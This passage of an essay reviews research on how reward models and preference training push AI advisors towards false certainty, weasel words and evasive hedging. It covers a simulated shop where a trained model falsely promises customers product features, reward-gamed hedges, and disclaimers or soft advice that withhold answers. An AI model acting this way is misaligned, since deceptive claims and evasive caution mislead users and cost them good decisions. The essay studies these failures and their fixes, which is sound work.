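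So the h in the illustration varies with how the hedge is worded. "There is a 70% chance of a permit by March" might earn as much reward as a flat "yes", or more, while "I'm not sure, but probably" earns less. A preference-based reward could in principle teach a model to give probabilities in a confident tone.

One reason this finding might not apply to AI advisors is that the participants were forecasting events nobody could know in advance. Many of the questions people ask an AI advisor have a settled answer, such as the capital of a country. An advisor that answers "70%" to such a question shows that it lacks a fact a better advisor would have, so raters could treat "70%" as they treat "not sure".

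Experiments with AI advice mostly measure whether people rely on an answer, not whether they would choose it over another. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people the openings of an imaginary AI agent's replies to hard questions about capital cities, and asked whether they would rely on the agent or look the answer up. The participants relied on openings such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, and on plain ones such as "The answer is" just as often. When the agent sounded unsure, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. Checking a doubtful answer is the right response to a hedge, but a developer who rewards a model when users accept its answers would count it as a failure.

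Hedges also don't always help people separate right answers from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier finding that hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept answers, without making users more accurate. The way an interface shows uncertainty can reverse its effect on acceptance. In the large experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants agreed with the AI more often when it marked its uncertainty token by token, roughly word by word. A single uncertainty signal for the whole answer made participants less confident in their own final answers.

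Listeners respond slowly when they learn that a confident advisor was wrong. In another part of their study, Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds with Marvin and told them after each round whether they had decided well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up earned nothing. For one group, Marvin gave five wrong answers in confident language during the first 20 rounds. Those participants relied on confident wrong answers 73% of the time. In the last 30 rounds, when Marvin's wording matched its accuracy perfectly, they made the right decision 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a group whose Marvin had begun by giving five correct answers in uncertain language.

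The exact figures are uncertain because only 25 people were recruited for each group, but the result suggests that false certainty does users lasting harm. A rater who compares two replies to a single question never sees that harm, having no history with the advisor.

### Reward models and open doubt

The same paper provided early evidence that reward models penalize open doubt. Zhou and colleagues had a small open reward model score replies to questions about capital cities, using common expressions of certainty or doubt. Plain statements received an average reward of 4.03. Strengthened ones, such as "I'm certain it's", averaged 0.82, and weakened ones, such as "I think it's", averaged −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89 gap between the plain and weakened averages implies that a rater would choose the plain statement 99.7% of the time.

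Human raters disliked hedging only slightly, and the reward model amplified that dislike, at least on this narrow set of questions. Zhou and colleagues also searched the preference data used to train the reward model. Weakening expressions appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, raters chose weakened texts 9% less often than plain ones. They also chose plain texts slightly more often than strengthened ones, so they weren't rewarding extra confidence.

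Trained models showed a similar pattern. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base version and the version trained on example replies both used more expressions that weaken a claim than expressions that strengthen one. The version trained with RLHF used more of the strengthening expressions.

Leng and colleagues found the same bias when replies stated their confidence as a number. They took pairs of replies in which one was known to be better, and added random confidence scores from 0 to 10. Given two copies of the same reply, the reward models consistently gave the higher reward to the copy with the higher score, even if the reply was the worse of its pair. When the worse reply had a high score and the better reply a low one, the reward models ranked the worse reply first much more often than they did without scores. Consistent with this bias, language models stated a wide range of confidence on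 a set of common-sense questions before preference training and mostly very high confidence after it.

Leng and colleagues propose two fixes. In the first, they train the reward model further so that high confidence raises the reward of replies that raters chose and lowers the reward of replies that raters rejected. On grade-school maths problems, this cut the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

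The second repair leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. Let r be the reward for the reply with the confidence statement removed, m the running average of such rewards, and s the stated confidence from 0 to 1. The adjusted reward is

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points to a reply that scores 1 point above average and subtracts 0.8 points from one that scores 1 point below.

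This adjustment is linear in s, so it favors extreme reports, like the distance penalty that made 100% the best report for a 70% belief. An advisor maximizes its expected reward by stating 100% if it expects its reply to score above average, and 0% otherwise. Both repairs also tie confidence to what raters like. The developer therefore doesn't need an answer key, but the model learns to be confident in false answers that raters like.

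Newer reward models still have the problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top model on a leading benchmark and the older one Zhou and colleagues had used. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to maths, knowledge and reasoning questions. All five models gave higher rewards to direct wrong answers than to hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

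Preferring a direct right answer to a hedged right one is reasonable, because the direct answer is more useful. The preference is harmful when it favors a direct wrong answer over a hedged one, whether the hedged answer is right or wrong.

Fein and colleagues found that a fairly simple change removes much of this bias. They calculated the average difference in a reward model's internal activity between hedged and direct versions of the same answers, then subtracted that difference from the activity before the model computed its reward. Afterwards, the model gave direct answers the higher reward on questions where it could pick out the right answer, and hedged answers the higher reward where it couldn't. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The researchers didn't train an advisor on the corrected rewards, so the effect on advice is unknown.

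### False claims in a simulated shop

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that preference training can produce false certainty. In a simulated shop, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model advised customers who wanted a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The model could see the product details, but the customers could not. For the cheapest product, the researchers varied whether these details listed the feature as present, absent or unspecified. The table below shows how often the model described the feature to customers in each of these ways before and after preference training.

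| What the advisor's table showed | Told customer "yes" | Admitted not knowing | Told customer "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

When the truth was unknown, the advisor went from usually saying so to almost always making a false promise. When the table showed that a product lacked a feature, the advisor still told two-thirds of customers that the product had it.

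After the training, the model seems to have kept most of its information about the products but stopped reporting it. Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that its claims no longer reliably matched those beliefs.

Much of the effect's size comes from the set-up. The models were small, and no human customer took part in the training. The advisors came from *RLHS*, an earlier paper by the same team (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a larger Llama model served as both the customer and the rater. That simulated customer chose between two conversations before learning whether the product met its needs, so it had almost no way to catch a false claim. In terms of the illustration above, d was close to zero. An advisor trained on a broad mixture of tasks, some of which raters can check, would probably change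 less.

*RLHS* also tests a fix in which the rater sees a simulated outcome before judging. After the customer decides, a simulator works out what happens, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution, and the rater then compares the conversations. The simulator doesn't need to be perfect. Its prediction doesn't depend on what the advisor told the customer, so the advisor can't raise its reward by making the customer too hopeful. In the shop, the simulator can look up the answer in a product table. For the permit, it would have to guess what the planning office will do, but an advisor's confident tone still wouldn't change the guess.

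The team then tested both kinds of advisor on 200 people, who rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Rater's choice during training | Satisfaction before outcome | Satisfaction after outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

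Before the outcome, people liked the two advisors about equally. Once they knew what they had bought, they rated the first advisor more than a point lower. These were real people, so immediate ratings have this weakness with human raters as well as simulated ones. The regret rate was based on whether buyers kept or returned the product, so it shows that the false promises worsened people's decisions as well as their moods.

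### Rewards for vagueness

In the same shop, preference training also made the advisor vaguer. Liang and colleagues used another language model to find "weasel words", vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, as in "studies suggest our product may help in some cases". The use of weasel words rose by 26.8%, and unverified claims by 55.6%. On two broader sets of prompts, one covering 100 kinds of AI assistant and the other political topics, weasel words rose by about 10%.

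These counts are rough, because people hardly agree on which words are weasel words or which phrases are empty. Agreement among the human annotators on these labels was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model that did the counting matched the majority of annotators 70–90% of the time. Weasel words seem to have done less damage than other habits. After training, they no longer predicted worse purchases, whereas true but misleading statements predicted much worse ones.

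Liang and colleagues also tested five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on political questions. Weasel words were the most common fault and appeared in 36% to 83% of replies about political opinions. These results can't isolate the effect of preference training, since developers also write policies against models taking sides.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how four reward models score vague answers. They took 100 questions, mostly about language technology, that call for specific answers, and had a language model write a specific answer and a vague one to each. For a question about the benefits of exercise, a specific answer might explain that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while a vague one might say that it "helps with weight" and "supports health". Three people chose between the answers to each question, and the researchers compared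 the majority choice with the models' rewards.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. They gave the vague answer the higher reward much more often than people chose it. Three commercial models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also favoured vague answers more than people did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may have penalized vague statements less in the training data because such statements are harder to prove false. They don't test this explanation. Their vague answers make many general points, while their specific ones make a few detailed points, so a reward model might instead be rewarding breadth, which often goes with a thorough answer.

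The paper tries to reduce this bias by training the reward model further on pairs in which the vague answer is marked as worse. It treats four other biases the same way: length, list formatting, jargon and flattery. Across all five, the reward model's disagreement with the human majority fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

### A judge that checks every claim

Checking claims one at a time could penalise false certainty. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) tried this with a model that writes long descriptions of images. A strong judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compared each description with a reference, checked the image wherever the two differed to see which was right, and counted the errors. The judge had instructions to treat "possibly red" or "red or orange" as an error when the image clearly showed the colour.

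The researchers still had to add a separate penalty for hedging. A program counted phrases such as "possibly", "appears" and "hard to tell", and allowed one for every 90 words. Each extra hedge cut the remaining reward by about 10%, so five cut it by 39%. The trained model used 0.89 hedges per hundred words with this penalty and 1.75 without it, or roughly two versus four in a 250-word description.

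The extra hedges made the descriptions look better without making them more truthful. The model trained without the penalty averaged 0.52 more errors per image than the reference descriptions, while the model trained with it averaged 0.68 more. But on 160 images with descriptions written by people, the model trained without the penalty made slightly more false statements, 1.60 per image compared with 1.52. These differences are small, but they are what we would expect if the judge had failed to catch some of the hedges.

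Giving each description a single overall score from 0 to 10 had a different side effect. The model quickly learned to write short, cautious descriptions with fewer false statements but more missing facts. The judge was again instructed to penalize strategic hedging, but a model can also avoid being wrong by leaving things out, and a single score doesn't show what is missing.

### Why certainty and vagueness can grow together

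The earlier illustration can include a vague statement as a third option. Suppose "Permit times vary, and a lot depends on the planning office" earns 0.9. It sounds informed and contains nothing that a rater could catch. "I'm not sure, but probably" still earns 0.8, because the doubt is visible and costs approval. For an advisor with a 70% belief, the average rewards are:

| Errors the rater catches | Flat claim | Vague statement | Open doubt |
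|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The flat claim gets the highest reward until the rater catches a third of the errors, and the vague statement gets the highest reward after that. Open doubt never gets the highest reward. A developer who only makes raters better at catching errors would therefore move this advisor from false certainty to vagueness. For honest doubt to get the highest reward, the developer would also have to make raters mark vague statements down or stop marking doubt down.

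The experiments only partly fit this pattern. The simulated shop, where raters could check almost nothing, led mostly to false promises, and the image judge, which checked a great deal, led to hedges. But weasel words also increased in the shop, where the illustration predicts only flat claims. A likely reason is that a real reply contains many statements, so an advisor can promise 8K resolution in one sentence and be vague about sound quality in the next. The image judge also failed to mark down some open hedges, so expressing doubt doesn't lower approval with every judge.

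Some newer reward models match confidence to correctness better than early ones did. Fein and colleagues labelled answers "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and measured the correlation between the label that earned the highest reward and whether the reward model had picked the right answer, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was 0.00 for the older model, but 0.27 and 0.35 for two newer ones based on Llama. A full-strength correction for the bias towards confidence raised the correlation for another newer model from 0.18 to 0.39. The same correction lowered it for the better Llama-based model from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because it also removed useful information about which answers deserved confidence.

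This is evidence against the idea that preference-based rewards always favour certainty. But all these questions had known answers, and a reward model that has learned the answers can check responses against them. It can't do this for an outcome that isn't known yet, such as whether the city will grant a particular permit by March.

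## How can an honest hedge be told from an evasive one?

Two advisors tell a client that a permit "could go either way". One believes the chance of getting it is 50%. The other believes it is 90% but doesn't want to be blamed if the permit doesn't come through. Because the wording is the same, a client or evaluator can only tell the honest hedge from the evasive one by comparing it with something else, such as the advisor's belief, its hedges on other questions, or its answer when it faces no penalty for being wrong. Each comparison catches only some evasive hedges.

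### Comparing the hedge with the belief

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned the most direct test into a score. A claim's decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give it, judging only by the wording. The model's confidence is the share of 20 further answers that don't contradict the claim. The score is

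1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model says without hedging that the heritage office handles a permit, but names another office in 8 of 20 further answers. Its confidence is then 60%, while a reader takes the claim as 100% certain, and this gap of 40 percentage points reduces the score from 1 to 0.6. If the model had written "probably", and readers took that as 70% certain, the gap would have been 10 points and the score 0.9.

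To compare models, Yona and colleagues averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally. A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. Five versions of GPT and Gemini scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt, because none of them hedged. When the prompt asked them to hedge if unsure, the best score was 0.70, and the models often hedged answers they were confident in.

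The score has a weakness, though. If readers took "maybe" to mean 50%, a model that gave that answer to every question would have answers only 25 points away from its own confidence on average. It would score 0.75, more than any model in the study.

Later work brought models' hedges closer to their actual uncertainty. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports gains of up to 61% from better prompts alone. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema, Ilia and colleagues added hedges to models' own answers to reflect how much those answers varied, then trained the models on the hedged answers.

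Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained small models to give each sentence a confidence score that matched how consistently the model agreed with itself. Among replies with a better-than-average match, training gave more weight to those where the model had also accurately predicted how good the match would be. A second model then turned the scores into words.

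On a revised version of the score, two 8-billion-parameter models trained this way averaged 0.82 and 0.83 across ten question sets for hedges expressed in words. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with a prompt designed to help them. The training didn't lower the small models' accuracy, so a developer can get matching hedges without giving up right answers.

A model's stated confidence can match its belief and still mislead, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times should sound certain by this standard. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such errors "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix. They also warn that a model could learn to hedge in response to superficial cues, such as an obscure name in the question, whether or not it knows the answer.

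### Easy and hard cases

An evaluator can catch an advisor that always says "maybe" by mixing questions the advisor nearly always gets right with questions it often gets wrong. An honest advisor hedges more on the hard ones. This test also works on people, who wouldn't give independent answers if asked the same question 20 times.

An evaluator has to distinguish hedging because a question is hard from hedging because a wrong answer would be dangerous. A question about a lethal dose of a common painkiller may be easy to answer but dangerous to get wrong, and a model that hedges there may be responding only to the danger. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious, even though users in those situations often have the most at stake in knowing the odds.

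The same hedging word can also express different levels of confidence on easy and hard questions. Liu and Cohan found that when GPT-5 used a given word, its confidence tended to be higher on question sets where it was more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.63. A client who learned how much confidence "probably" expressed on easy questions would therefore trust the word too much on hard ones.

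An advisor that shifts every estimate towards 50% can pass this test, because its hedges still vary. A client who knows the advisor's long track record can correct for that habit, but a new client can't.

### Words that no outcome can refute

In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in the CIA office that wrote it, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. Kent recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that colleagues who had agreed on the phrase had meant anything from 20–80 to 80–20. The phrase was so vague that each of them could have claimed to be right whether or not an attack came.

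Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner argue in *Superforecasting* (2015) that vague forecasts prevent accountability. If a forecaster says something "could" happen, no outcome counts against the forecast, so nobody can score it. Clients can't find out which forecasters to trust, and forecasters can't learn from their errors. Mandel and Barnes couldn't score hundreds of Canadian intelligence forecasts because they used such wording.

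The usual objection to numbers is that they convey false precision. An advisor who says "73%" may have done no calculation that could distinguish 73% from 65%, but a client may assume the advisor did. Words also have the advantage that they can convey where the doubt comes from, as Yona and colleagues point out.

Rounding solves part of the problem with little loss of accuracy. Rounding an honest belief to the nearest 10% moves it by at most 5 percentage points and raises the expected Brier score by at most 0.0025. Verbal categories are coarser. US intelligence standards define "likely" as anything from 55% to 80%, so a reader who assumes the middle of the range can be off by 12.5 points, which raises the expected score by up to 0.016.

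*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Jeffrey Friedman, Tetlock and colleagues, 2018) reports that nearly 900,000 forecasts about world politics became consistently less accurate when researchers replaced the numbers with coarser values that matched common verbal categories. According to Tetlock and Gardner, the best forecasters lost accuracy when their numbers were rounded to the nearest 5%, but ordinary forecasters lost little even when theirs were rounded to the nearest 20%. An advisor with no special skill can therefore say "about 70%" or "60 to 80%" without losing much accuracy.

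A number that an evaluator can score may still be evasive. An advisor can say "50%" about everything, or stay well calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. Some honest hedges can't be scored because no event will ever settle the question.

### Hedges that help someone decide

A hedge helps if it would lead some listener to act differently, or to find out something useful before acting. "70%" does this because clients with different sums at stake can act on it differently. "It depends on whether your building is protected" may do it better, because the client can look that up. For this reason, Yona and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that one confidence number isn't enough. A model's answer may be uncertain because the question is ambiguous, a fact is missing, or it's unclear what the developer wants the model to do, and each calls for a different hedge.

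Their paper also estimates how much information an advisor loses by abstaining. They simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as some published methods. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. If the model had labelled its doubtful answers as guesses, the listener would still have received them all and could have checked the important ones.

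This test is weak evidence of the advisor's motives. A confident falsehood also helps people decide, though they decide badly, and an honest advisor may be unhelpful because it has no relevant information.

### Taking away the blame

An evaluator can also ask the advisor the same question in a setting where a mistake wouldn't embarrass anyone. For example, a manager could collect a second, anonymous forecast from each analyst. An evaluator could give a language model the same symptoms twice, once as a message from a patient and once as an exam question. If the model gives a heart attack an 80% chance in the exam but tells the patient only that chest pain has many causes, its answer to the patient leaves out an estimate it could have given.

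Comparing an advisor's answers to exam questions and to real patients helps identify evasive hedging only if both cases contain the same evidence. Exam questions usually include every relevant fact, while patients leave things out, so more doubt about a real patient can be honest. It also helps to compare the probability and the recommendation separately. The chance of a heart attack doesn't depend on who would be blamed for a mistake, so the stated probability shouldn't either. The recommendation can reasonably differ, because only a real patient can act on it, for example by calling an ambulance.

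A model that hedges evasively does so because training rewarded such replies, not because it has a reputation to protect as it answers. It may therefore hedge the same way on an exam question. So while a change in its hedging between settings is evidence of evasion, consistent hedging doesn't prove honesty.

### The permit at 70%

An advisor that believes a permit has a 70% chance of being issued by March, and says so, passes every test, but the evaluator needs its forecasts for a few hundred permits to check its record.

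An advisor might instead believe 90% but say "70%" to be safe. The client still gets a usable number, and the city's decision still counts for or against it, but the number is wrong. The client with the 75% threshold waits, which costs $2,250 on average (0.9 × $2,500), when booking would have cost $750 (0.1 × $7,500). Exposing this hedge would require comparing the forecast with the advisor's belief, with the answer it would give if it couldn't be blamed, or with a long record of its forecasts.

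### A medical answer with a disclaimer

"I'm an AI and can't give medical advice" is a different sort of hedge because it describes the advisor in general. It would be equally true whether the answer was good or bad, so no outcome can count against it. It may still remind users to check, but it becomes evasive when it replaces an answer the model could have given.

Medical disclaimers in AI models' answers seem to have become rarer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 questions that patients commonly search for, asking each question three times. They counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or couldn't give medical advice, and excluded advice to see a doctor.

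| Year of release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper reports a similar fall for questions about medical images, to 1.05% in 2025. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which added disclaimers to 26–69% of answers, depending on the type of image.

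Other researchers have found far more disclaimers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports them in 82.8% of text answers about back pain, including all of those from ChatGPT 5, but in only 28% of answers about images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o added a disclaimer to 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays. Sharma and colleagues had found none in a late-2024 version of GPT-4o when they showed it mammograms. The studies' questions and definitions differ too much to give a single current rate.

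For a listener, it matters more whether disclaimers appear on the answers that deserve less trust. GPT-3.5 Turbo's disclaimers depended heavily on the topic, appearing in 80.7% of its answers about mental health and 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025) gave each model ten descriptions of eye problems, five times each, and judged which answers could harm the patient. DeepSeek R1 included a disclaimer in all five of its answers about dry eye, though none was harmful, and in none of its five answers about sudden double vision, though all were harmful. Overall, its disclaimers had almost no relationship with harm. ChatGPT-4o's answers were slightly more likely to be harmful on the problems where it gave fewer disclaimers. Ten cases are few, but nothing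 in them suggests that a patient could use the disclaimer as a warning.

Advice to see a doctor can be informative if it conveys how urgent the case is. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, collected 908 answers to 227 real patient messages from four models. About 97% of the answers advised consulting a professional, so that advice alone gave patients almost no information. Its urgency was more informative, because all four models recommended care more urgently when human raters had judged the case more urgent. An answer such as "Go to the emergency department now" helps a patient decide what to do, and a doctor could later judge it wrong.

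But the urgency of a patient's case doesn't measure the model's doubt. Three of the four models also told most patients with low-urgency complaints to see a doctor, even though the raters thought online advice was enough at first. This could reflect sensible caution about patients the models can't examine, or a habit that protects the developer. The study can't show which, because it doesn't compare the advice with the models' confidence.

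Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is. Adapting the disclaimer would help a patient judge the answer only if it also reflected how likely the model was to be wrong.

### A contested moral question

Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat from animals that lived well. No event will settle this, so a hedge isn't suspicious just because no outcome could refute it. The user can still ask what would count against the advisor's view. Someone can argue with "I lean towards thinking it's wrong, mainly because the animals lose years of life, and I'd change my mind if that loss didn't matter to them", but not with "There are many perspectives".

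An advisor can also separate the moral question from the factual ones inside it. Whether a method of slaughter causes pain is a matter of evidence, so an advisor that is vague about that too is probably avoiding the topic. An evaluator could compare the advisor's hedging on the moral question with its hedging on one where nearly everyone agrees, such as whether torturing animals for fun is wrong. The evaluator could also ask the model for its view several times, in neutral words, and see whether its answers vary.

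An advisor can also fail by committing too strongly. *Jagged Judges* (2026) cites an earlier finding that language models tend to take strong positions on questions where people clearly have no consensus. It also shows why evaluators should be careful about letting another model decide whether an answer hedges. Nine models gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether replies to political prompts hedged. Mild expressions of doubt changed about 12% of the verdicts, and claims that three independent reviewers disagreed changed 54%. These prompts have no agreed right answer, so nobody can say which verdict was better.

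An advisor may also have a good reason to withhold its opinion. Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution, Claude should not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues, and it may decline to give a view while acknowledging that it has one. An open refusal like this doesn't disguise the advisor's belief, because the user knows that the silence comes from a policy and doesn't conclude that the arguments are evenly balanced.

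### A controlling partner

A woman wrote that her husband monitors her phone, criticises her friendships and times her trips to the grocery store. The top comment on the Reddit forum r/relationship_advice called this controlling behaviour and told her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, described "a really challenging dynamic" and suggested couples counselling and a conversation about boundaries.

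The example comes from *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026), which compared four low-cost models' responses to 11,565 posts with the forum's highest-voted substantial comments on them. The models used warning terms such as "red flag" and "gaslighting" about as often as the commenters did, but were much less likely to recommend leaving. Van Nuenen measured this by counting words such as "leave" and "divorce" as a share of those words plus words such as "stay", "communicate" and "couples therapy".

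| Posts | Top comments | Models |
|---|---|---|
| All 11,565 | 0.58 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 891 that all four models classified as involving harm | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 153 where at least 70% of comments used the language of leaving | 0.87 | 0.34 to 0.57 |

One reading is that the models are evasive, because they identify harm but stop short of the advice that follows from it. Even on posts that all four identified as describing harm, they used nine times as much hedging language as the commenters. When van Nuenen told them to answer as a forum member would, the gap in recommendations to leave shrank by 38%, so the models can give blunter advice than they do by default. Van Nuenen considers safety training a plausible cause, though the study can't separate its effect from that of training data or other parts of the models' design.

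The models may instead be properly cautious. They have only one side of the story and can't check whether the woman has money or somewhere to go. Commenters don't know these things either, but the forum's voting system favours certainty and bluntness. Van Nuenen compares the models with the forum without treating it as a standard of good advice, and grants that strangers take real risks with people when they urge them to leave after hearing only one side.

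The gap between the models and the top comments is widest on the clearest cases, where honest uncertainty should be smallest. This is Van Nuenen's main argument for a built-in limit, but it is weaker than it looks. The 153 clearest posts qualified because commenters wrote about leaving, so a high figure for the top comments was almost guaranteed. The models' figures also rose on these posts, by 40% to 70% of their starting values, compared with 50% for the comments. The models did distinguish clear cases from unclear ones, but they started from a much lower level, which could come from either evasion or caution. The instruction to imitate the forum doesn't show which, because a model can copy a blunt style without believing the advice.

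Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, give some reason to doubt that one-sided evidence explains the caution. They asked GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash about ambiguous situations, such as a date who laughed all evening but left without mentioning another meeting. In 63 of 72 replies, the models used words such as "maybe" but built the answer around a single reading. The other 9 left the question open. In 63 replies, the models also recommended an action that assumed a particular reading. One person coded the replies, using a strict definition, and a model may honestly favour one reading. Still, these models interpreted a stranger's motives from a few sentences. If models hold back mainly when the advice is to leave, the consequences of that advice may explain their caution better than thin evidence does.

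An advisor can hedge without hiding its belief by separating that belief from its recommendation. It could tell the woman that her account very probably describes a pattern of control, and that it has heard only her side. It could then suggest steps that make sense even if it has misjudged the marriage, such as speaking to a domestic violence service and keeping her documents somewhere safe. Recommending couples counselling sounds neutral, but it assumes that the relationship will continue and that the problem belongs to both partners, so it firmly commits the advisor to a view that is wrong if her account is accurate.

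### What developers ask for

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked possible results from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. The RLCR reward, which gives a point for a right answer and subtracts a Brier penalty, produces the same order. If confident answers state 100% confidence and hedged ones state 70%, the five results earn 1, 0.91, 0, −0.49 and −1. Binary grading doesn't produce this order, because it gives every wrong answer the same score as no answer.

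Ranking results from best to worst doesn't set the abstention threshold, which depends on how much worse each result is than the one before. A ranking also leaves room for evasion, because a lenient grader could count a true, cautious answer like "Permit times vary" as hedged and right, the second-best result, when it should count as no answer.

Anthropic's constitution calls for Claude's confidence to follow the evidence, even when that conflicts with official bodies. It also prohibits vague answers meant to avoid controversy. This rule addresses evasion more directly than a ranking does, but a grader can see that an answer is vague but not why.

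Some hedges also come from the business that deploys the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows users and the businesses that build on its models to override some default behaviours, so a company could ask for more caution than the model would otherwise show. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced the tests that OpenAI now uses to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec, but a model can follow it perfectly and still give a client a hedge that a company requested because it feared complaints.
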